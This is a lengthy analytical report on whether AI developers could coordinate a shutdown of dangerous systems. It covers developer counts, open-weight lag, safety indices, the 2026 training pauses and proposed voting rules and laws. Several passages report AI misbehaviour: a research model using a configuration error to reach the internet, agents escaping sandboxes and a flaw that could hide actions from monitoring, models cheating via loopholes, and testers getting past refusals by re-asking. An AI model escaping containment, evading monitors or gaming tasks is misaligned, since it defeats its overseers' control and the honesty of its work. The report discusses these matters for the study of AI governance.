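A better test would turn the earlier example of actors with private test results into a game for money. Any one participant could run a shared project, and everyone would then gain or lose the same amount depending on whether it was safe or dangerous. Groups of two would not help, because they should run a dangerous project equally often whether or not participants correct for the fact that any one of them can run it. With groups of fifteen, the predicted rates with and without correction differ so much that ten groups facing a dangerous project would be enough to tell them apart. If every participant corrected, the chance that nine or more of the ten groups would run it is about 0.3%. A result between the two predictions seems likely, and it would show roughly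 how many people fail to correct.

The experimenters could then give some participants more to gain from the project than others, and let everyone see all the test results before choosing. Holdouts who had merely been unlucky with their tests should change their minds, while those with more to gain should still hold out. Varying the two sources of disagreement separately would show whether differences among participants matter more than group size when the danger is great, as the model predicts.

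Testing Polborn's prediction would require a different version of the experiment, in which players choose how far to go and the one who goes furthest is most likely to win a prize. Counting disasters would take roughly 300 groups of each size to reliably distinguish the danger with two players from the danger with twenty, even when going slightly further greatly improves a player's chance of winning. Comparing how far players choose to go would require far fewer groups.

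An experiment could come closer to an irreversible loss if one disaster ended the session and wiped out everything participants had earned that day. Participants should play only once, with no practice rounds against one another. Even then, they would be risking only an afternoon's pay, and they may be more or less careful when a company or a country is at stake.

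## How many AI developers could hold out, and how far their caution differs

In the laboratory, experimenters choose how many people play and what each can gain. Nobody sets those numbers for AI, so anyone who wants to apply the models has to estimate how many actors could hold out and how much their caution differs. The actors are easier to count, because developers release AI systems on known dates and outsiders can test them. Their willingness to shut a system down is much harder to measure, since hardly anyone has had to make that choice.

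### Counting the developers

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks progress in AI, combines the results of many tests into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. OpenAI's GPT-5, from August 2025, scores 150, and GPT-5.5, from April 2026, scores about 158. By May 2026 at least four developers had released a model that scores 155 or more: OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and Meta. Lowering the threshold to 150 adds two Chinese companies, Moonshot and Alibaba, which makes six, and lowering it to 146 adds Elon Musk's xAI and the Chinese companies Z.ai and DeepSeek, which makes nine.

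The number of actors therefore depends on the level at which a system becomes dangerous, which nobody knows. In the model of the unilateralist's curse, with a true value of −1 and a spread of 1, the chance of at least one holdout is 50% with four developers, 65% with six and 79% with nine. The scores are also less exact than these cut-offs suggest. Epoch AI's margin of error for Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 is 148 to 159, and Z.ai's GLM-5.1 scored less than a tenth of a point below 150.

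The count also depends on the date. The table shows how many developers had released a model at each of two levels, based on Epoch AI's scores and release dates.

| Date | Developers at 150 or above | Developers at 155 or above |
|---|---|---|
| 7 August 2025 | 1 (OpenAI) | 0 |
| 18 November 2025 | 2 (Google DeepMind joins) | 0 |
| 5 February 2026 | 3 (Anthropic joins) | 2 (OpenAI and Anthropic) |
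| 19 February 2026 | 3 | 3 (Google DeepMind joins) |
| 8 April 2026 | 4 (Meta joins) | 4 (Meta joins) |
| 20 April 2026 | 6 (Moonshot and Alibaba join) | 4 |

For a little over three months, OpenAI had the only model at 150. If evidence had emerged then that such models were dangerous, OpenAI could have shut them down alone, although three months is not long to find out whether a model is dangerous. By the end of February 2026, it would also have needed Google DeepMind and Anthropic to cooperate. After 20 April, it would have needed the cooperation of everyone with a copy of Kimi K2.6, because Moonshot published that model's weights. No developer was ever alone at 155, because OpenAI and Anthropic released models at that level on the same day.

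The count is probably too low because it relies on release dates. Developers test and use their models before releasing them, sometimes for months, as Anthropic did with Mythos, and a system is still running even if only its developer's staff can use it. The table also leaves out governments with secret projects and anyone who has stolen a copy of a model.

### What happens when the weights are public

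Epoch AI found that since January 2026 the best open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, have trailed the best closed ones by four months on average, or 8 points on its index. The delay at a given score can be longer. The first open model in the table to score 150 came about eight and a half months after GPT-5.

The lag also varies by skill. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists the organisation's findings since 2025. The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested models' hacking ability and reports the results in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*

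| Source and date of estimate | Skill | Lag of open models |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | General capability | About 3 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General capability | 4 months |
| AISI, most of 2025 | Hacking | 6 to 10 months |
| AISI, mid-2026 | Hacking | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI, September 2026 | Following furniture assembly from photographs | About 7 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Hacking | 6 to 7 months |

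The general lag grew slightly while AISI's figure for hacking shrank, so extrapolating from any one row would be a mistake. The two organisations also use different tests, which may explain why their 2026 figures for hacking differ.

AISI gave each model 70 short tasks, with five attempts at each, and a simulated attack on a company network. The attack has 32 steps across about 20 machines, and AISI estimates it would take a human expert 20 hours. On the short tasks, Z.ai's GLM-5.2, from June 2026, did about as well as the best models released four months earlier. In the simulated attack, it got as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic had released almost seven months earlier. AISI regards the second comparison as weaker evidence because AISI has only a few such networks, and they contain no active defenders. It also warns against drawing conclusions about other abilities.

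Anyone who downloads a model's weights can remove its safeguards. DeepSeek's V4-Pro occasionally refused AISI's hacking tasks, but the testers got past the refusals by asking again. Running the models costs little. At the developers' advertised prices, one full attempt at the simulated attack cost about $85 with Claude Opus, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4-Pro.

At first, anyone with a copy still needs a powerful server or a cloud provider willing to rent them one. But Epoch AI estimated in August 2025 that models small enough to run on a home computer's graphics processor match the performance of frontier models within a year or less. The possible holdouts then grow from a few companies to everyone who can rent a server, and later to everyone with a good home computer.

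The lag therefore limits how long a partial shutdown can last. If the four developers at 155 had all switched off their systems in May 2026 because that level was dangerous, an open model at the same level would still have appeared within a few months, had the others kept their previous pace. The others might have slowed down, though, because some of them may rely on *distillation*, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. They couldn't do that with a system that was switched off.

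Open models may also take a long time to reach the dangerous level. AISI says its figures don't predict whether open models will repeat the large jumps in hacking ability it saw in two closed models in April 2026. In the summer, The Decoder reported on a joint British and American evaluation of Moonshot's next model, Kimi K3. Kimi K3 beat GLM-5.2 but trailed the leading American models by a wide margin at exploiting flaws in the Chrome browser. CAISI, the American government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, had also judged GLM-5.2 significantly less capable than the strongest closed American models.

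How many companies could have a dangerous system depends on the kind of danger. Models that trail the frontier can still do damage. Epoch AI found in October 2026 that Z.ai's GLM-5.3 could turn published security fixes for Firefox into working attacks before users received the update, at a cost of about $1,000 each. If the danger comes from abilities that only a leap at the frontier produces, the number of companies with such a system may stay at two or three for longer than the average lag behind the frontier implies.

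### Measuring caution

The broadest comparison of developers' caution is the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026). The institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, asked seven experts to grade nine companies on 37 indicators, using evidence up to 3 June 2026. The scale runs from 0 to 4.3.

| Company | Overall score | Overall grade | Grade for existential safety |
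|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | C+ | D+ |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | C | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | C | D |
| Meta | 1.32 | D+ | F |
| Z.ai | 0.88 | D− | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | D− | F |
| xAI | 0.65 | F | F |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | F | F |
| Mistral | 0.33 | F | F |

The overall scores have a standard deviation of about 0.8, but nobody can convert that into the spread the models use. A company can earn marks for watermarking its images, protecting whistleblowers and answering the institute's survey, none of which shows whether it would switch off a profitable system. The index also leaves out Moonshot, which published the first open model to pass 150.

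The grades for existential safety, which covers plans for controlling very advanced AI, are more relevant here, and they differ little. Six of the nine companies failed, and none scored above D+. If these grades did reflect willingness to shut down a dangerous system, the problem would be low willingness overall more than large differences between companies.

The reviewers' comments show differences that the grades don't. They describe Mistral's leaders as consistently downplaying the danger, which suggests the leaders think the risk is low. They found no evidence that xAI had a meaningful safety team, which could mean that xAI thinks the risk is low or that it tolerates more risk. They say Alibaba, DeepSeek and Z.ai leave existential safety entirely to the Chinese government, and they call this "complete passivity". This is a poor safety strategy, but it might make a shutdown easier, because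 if the three companies would stop whenever Beijing told them to, they count as one actor instead of three.

Developers' published policies show more directly what would make them stop. Mengesha's *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2026) describes the leading policies as containing firm commitments to halt or withhold deployment if the required safeguards are missing. By July, the Future of Life Institute reported that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped their pledges to pause unilaterally. Its reviewers found no procedure at xAI linking dangerous test results to deployment decisions. The other four companies had not published a full safety framework.

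These documents also change quickly. Anthropic put four versions of its policy into effect between 24 February and 26 May 2026. Most of the changes after the first were small, but a rival relying on one version would have had to keep checking whether it was still in effect.

It can also be unclear who at a company can stop a system, and a cautious safety team doesn't make the company cautious if someone less cautious has the final word. The institute's reviewers couldn't tell which body at Google DeepMind could halt a deployment without the executives' agreement, and they want OpenAI to remove its leaders' power to override its safety advisers.

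Anthropic, OpenAI and the head of Google DeepMind have all said that they would support slowing down or pausing, but only if well-resourced companies in several countries, including the United States and China, stopped at the same time on terms that others could verify. A developer in the shutdown game would say the same thing whether it preferred a general shutdown but doubted that the others would stop, or wanted to keep going and expected the conditions never to be met. The statements don't help to distinguish these motives, because they leave open what would trigger a pause and who would decide when it ended.

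Surveys measure how dangerous experts think AI is, but not how much risk they would accept. The 2023 survey mentioned earlier found that AI researchers disagree widely about the chance of power-seeking AI, but most respondents are not the executives and officials who would decide whether to keep a dangerous system running.

Tests of the AI models show large differences too. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports that the safety company Gray Swan measured how often models cheat by exploiting a loophole to score well without doing the task. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of cases and Google DeepMind's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%. On another test, in which attackers hid instructions in the material a model was reading, two of Google DeepMind's Gemini 4 models resisted best. The same company can therefore look like the most or least careful,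 depending on the test. These results bear on a different assumption in the theoretical models, that every running system is about equally dangerous. If the systems differ this much, it matters a great deal which developer holds out.

A better measure would record each actor's plans before it has to act. Mengesha proposes a public registry in which developers, cloud providers and government agencies would file plans for the same set of scenarios, stating what would make them act and how. They might also post bonds that they would lose if they didn't follow through. Because they would all answer the same questions, the differences between their answers would come close to the spread in the models. Mengesha explains that companies resist this because vague triggers preserve their freedom to act and their bargaining power with regulators and competitors.

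### The pauses of 2026

How developers respond when something goes wrong should reveal more than their policies do. In September 2026 one of OpenAI's research models used a configuration error to gain limited access to the internet, and the company stopped training its most capable models. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes the company as saying it resumed reinforcement learning (training by reward) and internal use of its frontier models on 1 October. OpenAI sells neither of these, so its customers could keep using its products throughout the pause.

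OpenAI used the pause to test its defences. Teams of AI agents tried to break out of the restricted environments in which the company trains and tests its models, and some succeeded. They found previously unknown flaws in open-source software, moved between systems and reached the live internet. OpenAI fixed the flaws and then restarted. *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), a Reuters story in The Straits Times, adds that two outside evaluators, METR and Redwood Research, had found further weaknesses in a pilot review earlier in the year, including one that could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI told the evaluators that it had repaired every weakness affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the repairs. OpenAI therefore decided for itself when to stop and when it was safe to restart.

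OpenAI announced on 23 October that it had resumed, 22 days after it did so. A rival that had stopped in sympathy and was waiting for that announcement would have stayed off for those 22 days. Delays like this make it harder for actors in the shutdown game to trust one another.

Anthropic delayed training its latest model for six weeks, nearly four times as long as OpenAI's pause. Neither this delay nor Anthropic's 14-day limit on using new models in research involved switching off a system that customers were already using.

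In 2026 the step closest to switching off a flagship AI system came from the US government rather than a developer. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public in June. Within days, according to the Future of Life Institute, the US Commerce Department ordered its suspension on national security grounds. *AISN #77* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) describes the order as restricting access to Fable 5 and a related model, Mythos 5, because of their hacking abilities. The government also had OpenAI limit GPT-5.6 to "trusted partners" before its public launch on 9 July.

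The episode supports the view that other actors can stop a developer, because a state did so quickly and treated two competitors in much the same way. All four developers at 155 in May 2026 were American, so the US government could in principle have stopped all of them. At 150 it would also have needed the Chinese government's cooperation. Z.ai published GLM-5.2 in the same month that the US government suspended Fable 5, and no American order could recall the copies. The suspension order also fell well short of a shutdown, because it did not require the other developers to switch off models they had already released.

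The pauses did not lead to a wider halt. By mid-November, Mowshowitz was listing new models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Alibaba in *AI #195*, and reporting that Anthropic was about to go public. He judged that OpenAI's newest model matched Anthropic's on Epoch AI's index. This does not show whether the pauses slowed anyone down, because nobody knows when the models would have appeared otherwise.

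### What would count as evidence

These events do not prove that the least cautious actor decides, even though systems kept running whatever any one company did. Each company paused after an incident of its own, and a rival that heard about OpenAI's configuration error had little reason to think that its own systems had the same one. Some of the flaws that OpenAI found later were in software that other companies also use, including Brotli, a common data compression tool. But Brotli's maintainers had released a corrected version, so a rival could install the update and had no need to stop.

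A rough calculation shows that the pauses are weak evidence about whether rivals would follow a developer that stopped alone. Suppose the chance that they would follow is 10% on one view and 50% on another. If a developer switched off its main product and nobody followed, the odds in favour of the first view would be multiplied by 0.9/0.5, or 1.8, and six such cases would multiply them by 34. But on both views, rivals are very unlikely to copy an 11-day pause in training. If the chances are 2% and 5%, one pause that nobody copies multiplies the odds by only 1.03, and six multiply them by 1.2.

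A real test would be a case where the views lead to different predictions. A developer would have to switch off a system that customers depend on, because of a danger that other developers' systems probably share. The evidence of that danger would have to be public, and the system would have to stay off long enough for rivals to respond and for customers to leave.

| What happens after the first developer stops | View it supports |
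|---|---|
| Some rivals also stop and stay off, but one carries on | The least cautious actor decides |
| Rivals carry on and the first developer restarts | Shutdown is a coordination problem, and coordination has failed |
| Rivals stop without an order or a formal agreement | Coordination is possible, and one developer's example can start it |
| A rival carries on until a supplier or a state stops it | Other actors can overrule the least cautious one |

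Even then, it would be hard to tell whether a rival that carried on had better evidence of safety or accepted more risk. If the rival had filed a plan beforehand saying what evidence would make it stop, outsiders could compare the plan with what it did. They would also need to know when each developer stopped and restarted. OpenAI's three-week delay in announcing its restart suggests that they can't rely on developers to tell them promptly.

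## Whether agreements can take the decision away from the least cautious actor

In the pauses of 2026, each developer decided for itself when to stop and when to restart. An agreement could give that decision to a group, a vote or a government, and almost any of these would decide better than the least cautious developer. But the agreement would work only if that developer complied, and it has less reason to comply than any other.

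### The principle of conformity

Bostrom and colleagues propose a moral rule, the *principle of conformity*, for anyone who could take or block an action alone. Each actor should become less likely to act alone, by just enough that a group following the rule would act neither too often nor too rarely. The paper describes three ways to do this. Actors can deliberate, sharing evidence and reasoning until they agree. They can adjust their beliefs, as the bidders and jurors in the earlier examples do. Or they can defer, keeping their own opinion but letting someone else decide.

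Deference works even when actors can't agree and can't do the calculations. Bostrom and colleagues consider a rule under which the tallest person able to act decides for everyone. They don't expect anybody to adopt it, but it would end the curse, because one person's errors don't favour either acting or not acting. A majority vote does better. The table gives the average result for five actors when the spread is 1. With perfect knowledge, the group would shut down a system worth −1 and get 0, and would keep a system worth +1 running and get +1.

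| How the five decide | System worth −1 | System worth +1 |
|---|---|---|
| Each follows its own estimate | −0.58 | +1.00 |
| One chosen actor decides for all | −0.16 | +0.84 |
| Majority vote | −0.03 | +0.97 |
| All evidence pooled | −0.01 | +0.99 |

A majority vote works almost as well as pooling all the evidence, although each actor reveals only a yes or a no. Bostrom and colleagues suggest that an actor could also go ahead without a vote, but only if it predicts that a majority would agree. This prediction is easy in a shutdown, because a developer that sees four others stop already knows how they would vote.

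It is less clear who should have a vote. Bostrom and colleagues point out that some organisations can't act because they thought the project was a bad idea and never developed the means. Suppose that only the more optimistic half of potential developers built AI systems, and that the true value of running them is −1. Each developer then has a 32% chance of wrongly wanting to continue, instead of 16%, and a majority of five wrongly votes to continue 19% of the time, instead of 3%. Giving a vote to people who would bear the harm but don't build AI would correct for this.

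The principle binds only those who accept it. Suppose four of the five developers abide by a majority vote and the fifth follows its own estimate. The chance that a dangerous system runs is then 17%, compared with 58% when nobody defers and 3% when all five abide by the vote. If two developers follow their own estimates, it is 30%. These figures are probably too low, because they assume that the developers that refuse to be bound are no more optimistic than the rest. Bostrom and colleagues imagine a fifth nation that wants to vote on a climate project but will go ahead whatever the result. They see a case for excluding it, since it would influence the others without making the same sacrifice, and exclusion might give nations a reason to accept the vote, but excluding the fifth nation doesn't stop its project.

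Actors could instead defer to existing laws and customs. After two studies that some people thought could help makers of biological weapons, a group of scientific journals agreed to screen papers for possible misuse. The screening had no legal force, but researchers need journals to publish their work. Laws are stronger, though only within a country. Bostrom and colleagues warn that if everyone defers to national law, the nation that likes the project most decides. That would still be an improvement, because there would be fewer separate decision-makers. The six developers whose models scored at least 150 on Epoch AI's index in April 2026 answered to two governments. In the model, six separate judges wrongly keep a system running 65% of the time, and two do so 29% of the time.

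### Whether conformity would have done more harm than good

*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* objects that people who acted alone have often done much good. It names Oskar Schindler, Harriet Tubman, the physician Ignaz Semmelweis and Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who in 1983 dismissed a warning of incoming American missiles as a false alarm. A general rule against acting alone would add to the already heavy pressure to conform, which includes loyalty to friends, lost funding and, in some places, prison. The post maintains that in fields that need special caution, such as weapons, people already understand the dangers and few altruists act alone. It therefore advises opponents of a project to point to the specific harm the project would do.

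Bostrom and colleagues reply that the curse can be real even if lone actors have done more good than harm, because in the past it may have offset excessive deference to authority. Scientists have won prizes for being original and first since the Enlightenment, so that deference may now be weaker. Bostrom and colleagues also say that some verdicts would change if more people had a vote. For example, many people without security clearance might have voted for Ellsberg to leak the Pentagon Papers.

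The post's list is also a poor guide to shutdown. Petrov prevented a possible attack by declining to pass on an alarm, so he resembles a supplier that refuses to support a dangerous system more than a developer that insists on running one. The exception for dangerous fields depends on everyone recognising them, but developers disagree about how dangerous their systems are, and those that carry on usually say they are serving the public good. The worry about stifling independent thought is a fair reason not to defer to others about what to believe, but it isn't a reason to reject deference about what to do. A commenter on the post writes, "Think unilaterally, act multilaterally." Votes are more useful when the voters have formed their opinions separately.

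### A vote that counts one mistake as worse than the other

In *A Voting Architecture for the Governance of Free-Driver Externalities*, Weitzman (2015) works out what majority a group should require when doing too much of something is worse than doing too little. A simple majority treats the two mistakes as equally bad. His example is the free-driver problem in cooling the planet.

Each nation i has a preferred level of cooling, x_i. Each of its citizens loses λ for every unit by which the actual level y exceeds x_i, or 1 − λ for every unit by which y falls short. Weitzman sets λ at ¾, so a unit of too much cooling is three times as bad as a unit of too little. Without rules, the nation that wants the most cooling, the free-driver, sets the level, so y is the highest x_i.

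Now suppose that a proposal would raise the level slightly, and that a share W of people want more. They each gain 1 − λ per unit, and everyone else loses λ per unit. The increase does more good than harm when

(1 − λ) × W > λ × (1 − W),

which simplifies to W > λ. A rule that requires a share λ of the votes for any increase will therefore pass exactly those increases that help people overall. By the same reasoning, a share of 1 − λ should be enough to lower the level. With λ at ¾, that means three-quarters to go up and one-quarter to come down.

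The table applies this to five nations of equal size that prefer levels of 0, 1, 2, 4 and 10. For AI, the levels might stand for how much computing power runs a dangerous system.

| Level | Total loss | Share who want more | Does an increase pass? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.25 | 80% | Yes |
| 1 | 4.00 | 60% | No |
| 2 | 4.75 | 40% | No |
| 4 | 8.25 | 20% | No |
| 10 | 24.75 | 0% | No |

Without rules the level is 10. With the vote it is 1, which has the lowest total loss. The vote would still give 1 if the boldest nation wanted 100 instead of 10, so disagreement at the top of the range no longer affects the level.

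If a system can only be on or off, the same rule would let it run only with the consent of four out of five actors. But if wrongly running it is 99 times as bad as wrongly stopping it, Weitzman's rule requires 99% approval, so one refusal among five stops it. The earlier calculation, for actors who make honest mistakes, called for two refusals. The rules differ because Weitzman's voters want different things, and a lone objector really would be harmed if the system ran, whereas a lone objector among voters who all want the same thing has probably made a mistake.

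Weitzman describes an international assembly that votes in proportion to population, with an executive to punish nations that disobey and courts to settle disputes. He admits this is almost surely naive, since few international votes have ever been binding. His mathematics also relies on everybody losing at the same rates, which he does not strongly justify.

Whether all the nations would sign depends heavily on when they are asked. In the example, the nation that wants 10 loses nothing without rules and 2.25 under the vote, so it would refuse. But if the nations signed before any of them knew its own preference, each would expect to lose 4.95 without rules and 0.80 under the vote, and all five would sign. Weitzman hopes for such a convention well before cooling the planet becomes a realistic option. AI developers and their governments already know a good deal about who is ahead, and those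 in the lead can guess how much they would lose under a vote.

### Paying the reluctant

The other parties can offer a reluctant one incentives to agree instead of outvoting it. The economist Scott Barrett has analysed the eradication of smallpox in this way. Eradication is a weakest-link good, because the virus could spread again from any country that still had it. Rich countries had already eliminated the disease at home but were still vaccinating people in case it returned, and they could stop paying for this only after the poorest countries had eliminated it too. The World Health Organization stepped up its campaign in 1967, at a cost of about $300 million, of which international donors paid roughly a third. The last natural case occurred in Somalia in 1977.

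In the shutdown game, cautious AI developers could pay the others to accept a general shutdown only if few developers are close to bankruptcy. At a 5% risk of catastrophe, each of the four cautious developers gains 4 from a shutdown, and the one close to bankruptcy loses 5.5. The four could together pay it a little over 5.5 and keep about 2.6 each. If two of the five were close to bankruptcy, the other three would gain 12 and have to pay a little over 11, so payment would barely work. If three were, the other two would gain only 8 and have to pay more than 16.5, so payment would fail.

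Payment also helps when a holdout thinks the risk is lower. If the near-bankrupt developer estimated the risk at 1%, it would want a payment of 9.9 to stop, which the other four could still afford. But developers would have a reason to exaggerate their reluctance, and payment fails if the number of potential holdouts keeps growing. Once a model's weights are public, anyone with a copy could ask for money to switch it off, then restart it after being paid.

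Smallpox was an unusually favourable case in other ways. The virus had no animal host, and it left a rash that any health worker could recognise, so a country could not easily conceal an outbreak. Laboratories were harder to monitor. According to Ken Alibek, a senior official in the Soviet biological weapons programme who later defected, the Soviet Union kept secretly producing the virus after the eradication campaign it had proposed. An AI system running privately on its developer's machines would be similarly hard to monitor.

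### A pause with an end in sight

In mid-1974 a large group of American microbiologists agreed to stop research on recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms, until they had discussed its safety together. Bostrom and colleagues report that the moratorium held until February 1975, when participants at a conference at Asilomar in California broadly agreed on guidelines for resuming the work.

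The moratorium had no legal force, and scientists abroad were not party to it. Several things probably made it easy to keep. It lasted well under a year, and everybody knew that a meeting would follow. Academic scientists gain little from an experiment they can't publish, so anyone who broke the agreement would have had to reveal it to benefit. The commercial stakes were also small, since Genentech, which built its business on the technique, was not founded until 1976.

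AI developers lack most of these advantages. They earn money from their systems every day and can profit from a model without telling anyone. But they could copy the short time limit and the fixed meeting. A developer asked to stop for eight months, with a date for reviewing the evidence, risks less than one asked to stop indefinitely, and it can expect its rivals to see it the same way.

### The joint initiatives of 2026

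In July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately slowing automated AI research. The signatories included Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. Mowshowitz notes in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that they asked for mechanisms to be ready if needed, not for a slowdown now. John Schulman, chief scientist of Thinking Machines, signed because the statement "helps establish common knowledge" that coordination might become necessary. Such common knowledge has some value in the shutdown game, but the signatories did not commit their employers to anything.

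*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), published in September, proposed three steps. AI companies would first give outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees, much as bank supervisors sometimes work inside banks. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the speed of AI progress. Finally, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed to the first step whatever anyone else did, but the other two depend on agreement. Amodei sees the evaluators as the way to verify any later promises. If they could cut each developer's chance of failing to stop from 5% to 1%, the largest group that could sustain a shutdown in the earlier example would grow from 14 developers to 69.

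*AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the four biggest AI companies responded by endorsing a slower pace within nine hours. According to The Indian Express's *Should frontier AI development slow down?*, Sam Altman of OpenAI promised to admit evaluators too, and Elon Musk wrote "Dario is right". Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said that the essay pointed "towards the right path forward" but that details remained to be worked out, according to Yeni Şafak's *Top AI leaders back Amodei’s call to slow frontier development*. Altman's promise means more than the endorsements, because outsiders can check whether evaluators are there. Everybody has a reason to express general support for a slower pace, just as everybody has a reason to say "favourable" in Barbieri and Malueg's model.

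A real slowdown agreement might also be illegal. Competition law generally forbids rivals to agree to hold back their products, whatever their reasons. Lawfare warns that the law might condemn a joint pause, even one with good triggers and verification. *Enabling Frontier Lab Coordination to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) describes concern inside AI companies that working together would draw antitrust scrutiny. Amodei wanted an exemption, while Altman said companies needn't wait for one to start giving the public confidence in their safety. Both could be right, because a joint shutdown restricts what companies sell, while letting evaluators in doesn't.

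Critics also doubted the motives behind the plan. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, welcomes regulation but asks whether the industry should police itself, and points out that Anthropic was winning the race it proposed to slow. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* argues that the plan would protect established companies from newcomers. It also questions the evaluators' independence, partly because Anthropic is paying one of them, Accenture, $1 billion over five years. Such doubts weaken verification, because a rival that suspects an evaluator of protecting its client can't rely on a clean report.

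Governments responded less warmly to the call for a slowdown. Trump rejected it, saying "whoever wins AI wins", and the Chinese state newspaper *Global Times* called it an attempt to hold back China's AI, according to *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, a newsletter by the commentator Alberto. Both governments still took smaller steps that month. Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which NDTV Profit described in September 2026 as voluntary and legally unenforceable. Axios reported the same month that the United States and China had agreed to a dialogue on superintelligence and a channel for reporting AI incidents.

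| Initiative | Who is outside it | Does it depend on others? | Would anyone see a breach? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employees' statement, July | The companies themselves | It promises no restraint | There is nothing to breach |
| Evaluators at Anthropic and OpenAI, from September | Any developer that doesn't admit them | No, at Anthropic | Probably, if evaluators can publish their findings |
| Amodei's plan for democracies to limit AI progress | China, and holders of published weights | Yes | Only where evaluators have access |
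| White House accord, September | Every company that didn't sign, including all Chinese developers | Each company can withdraw | Outside auditors might, but no law punishes it |
| US–China dialogue and incident channel, September | All other states | It needs both governments | Only if a government reports its own incidents |

None of these would require a developer to switch off a system. The incident channel could still make outside intervention less dangerous, because a government that can ask about an alarm before acting on it is less likely to sabotage a harmless project. In the earlier example of monitoring a rival, 73% of alarms were false.

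### Putting the limit into law

According to InfoCom's Greek news report *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026), Amodei welcomed the White House accord but argued that one company breaking its voluntary commitments is enough to endanger the public, which is the weakest-link rule. He proposes legislation because, as he wrote in September, regulation "covers even those who are unwilling to cooperate voluntarily".

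On 30 November he outlined five principles for an American law. Developers would have to assess the risks of models they train or use internally as well as those they release. Government agencies or licensed testers would examine the models, and evaluators would work inside the companies. A developer would wait 60 to 90 days before using a more capable model to help build its successors. The government could block training or operation if a model's abilities passed certain limits without a matching improvement in safeguards. States could set stricter rules, and companies that complied would remain liable for harm they caused.

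The last principle comes closest to shutdown, since it would let the government switch off a system whose developer wanted to keep it running. The waiting period is a rare measure of how much a developer's restraint depends on what others do. Anthropic plans to wait 14 days on its own, about a sixth to a quarter of the wait Amodei wants the law to require of every developer. A developer that thought a 90-day wait was right and expected its rivals to observe one would presumably wait the full 90 days.

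Some lawmakers want to go further. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) reports that Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to ban superintelligent AI permanently. Trump has argued for lighter rules because China might catch up. Amodei's proposal was only an outline at the start of December, and a president who opposes strict rules can veto a bill that imposes them.

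Even if Congress passed it, the law would bind only companies under US jurisdiction. Amodei would deal with China mainly by restricting its access to chips, data centres and model weights. This might delay a foreign holdout but would not give it a reason to agree. Toda Peace Institute's *the limits of a coalition of democracies* argues that risks this large need rules that extend beyond one group of countries. It proposes that the UN General Assembly start a process on verifying frontier AI, drawing on experience of arms control between rivals. It also proposes that a broader international body have the authority to restrict the most dangerous systems.

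Wider membership would include the likely holdouts, which no agreement among democracies can do, but it would also let them obstruct decisions. If the body needed every major power's consent to restrict a system, the government behind that system could refuse, as the permanent members of the Security Council do. If a supermajority could overrule that government, someone would still have to enforce the decision against it. A government that expected to be overruled might not join at all.
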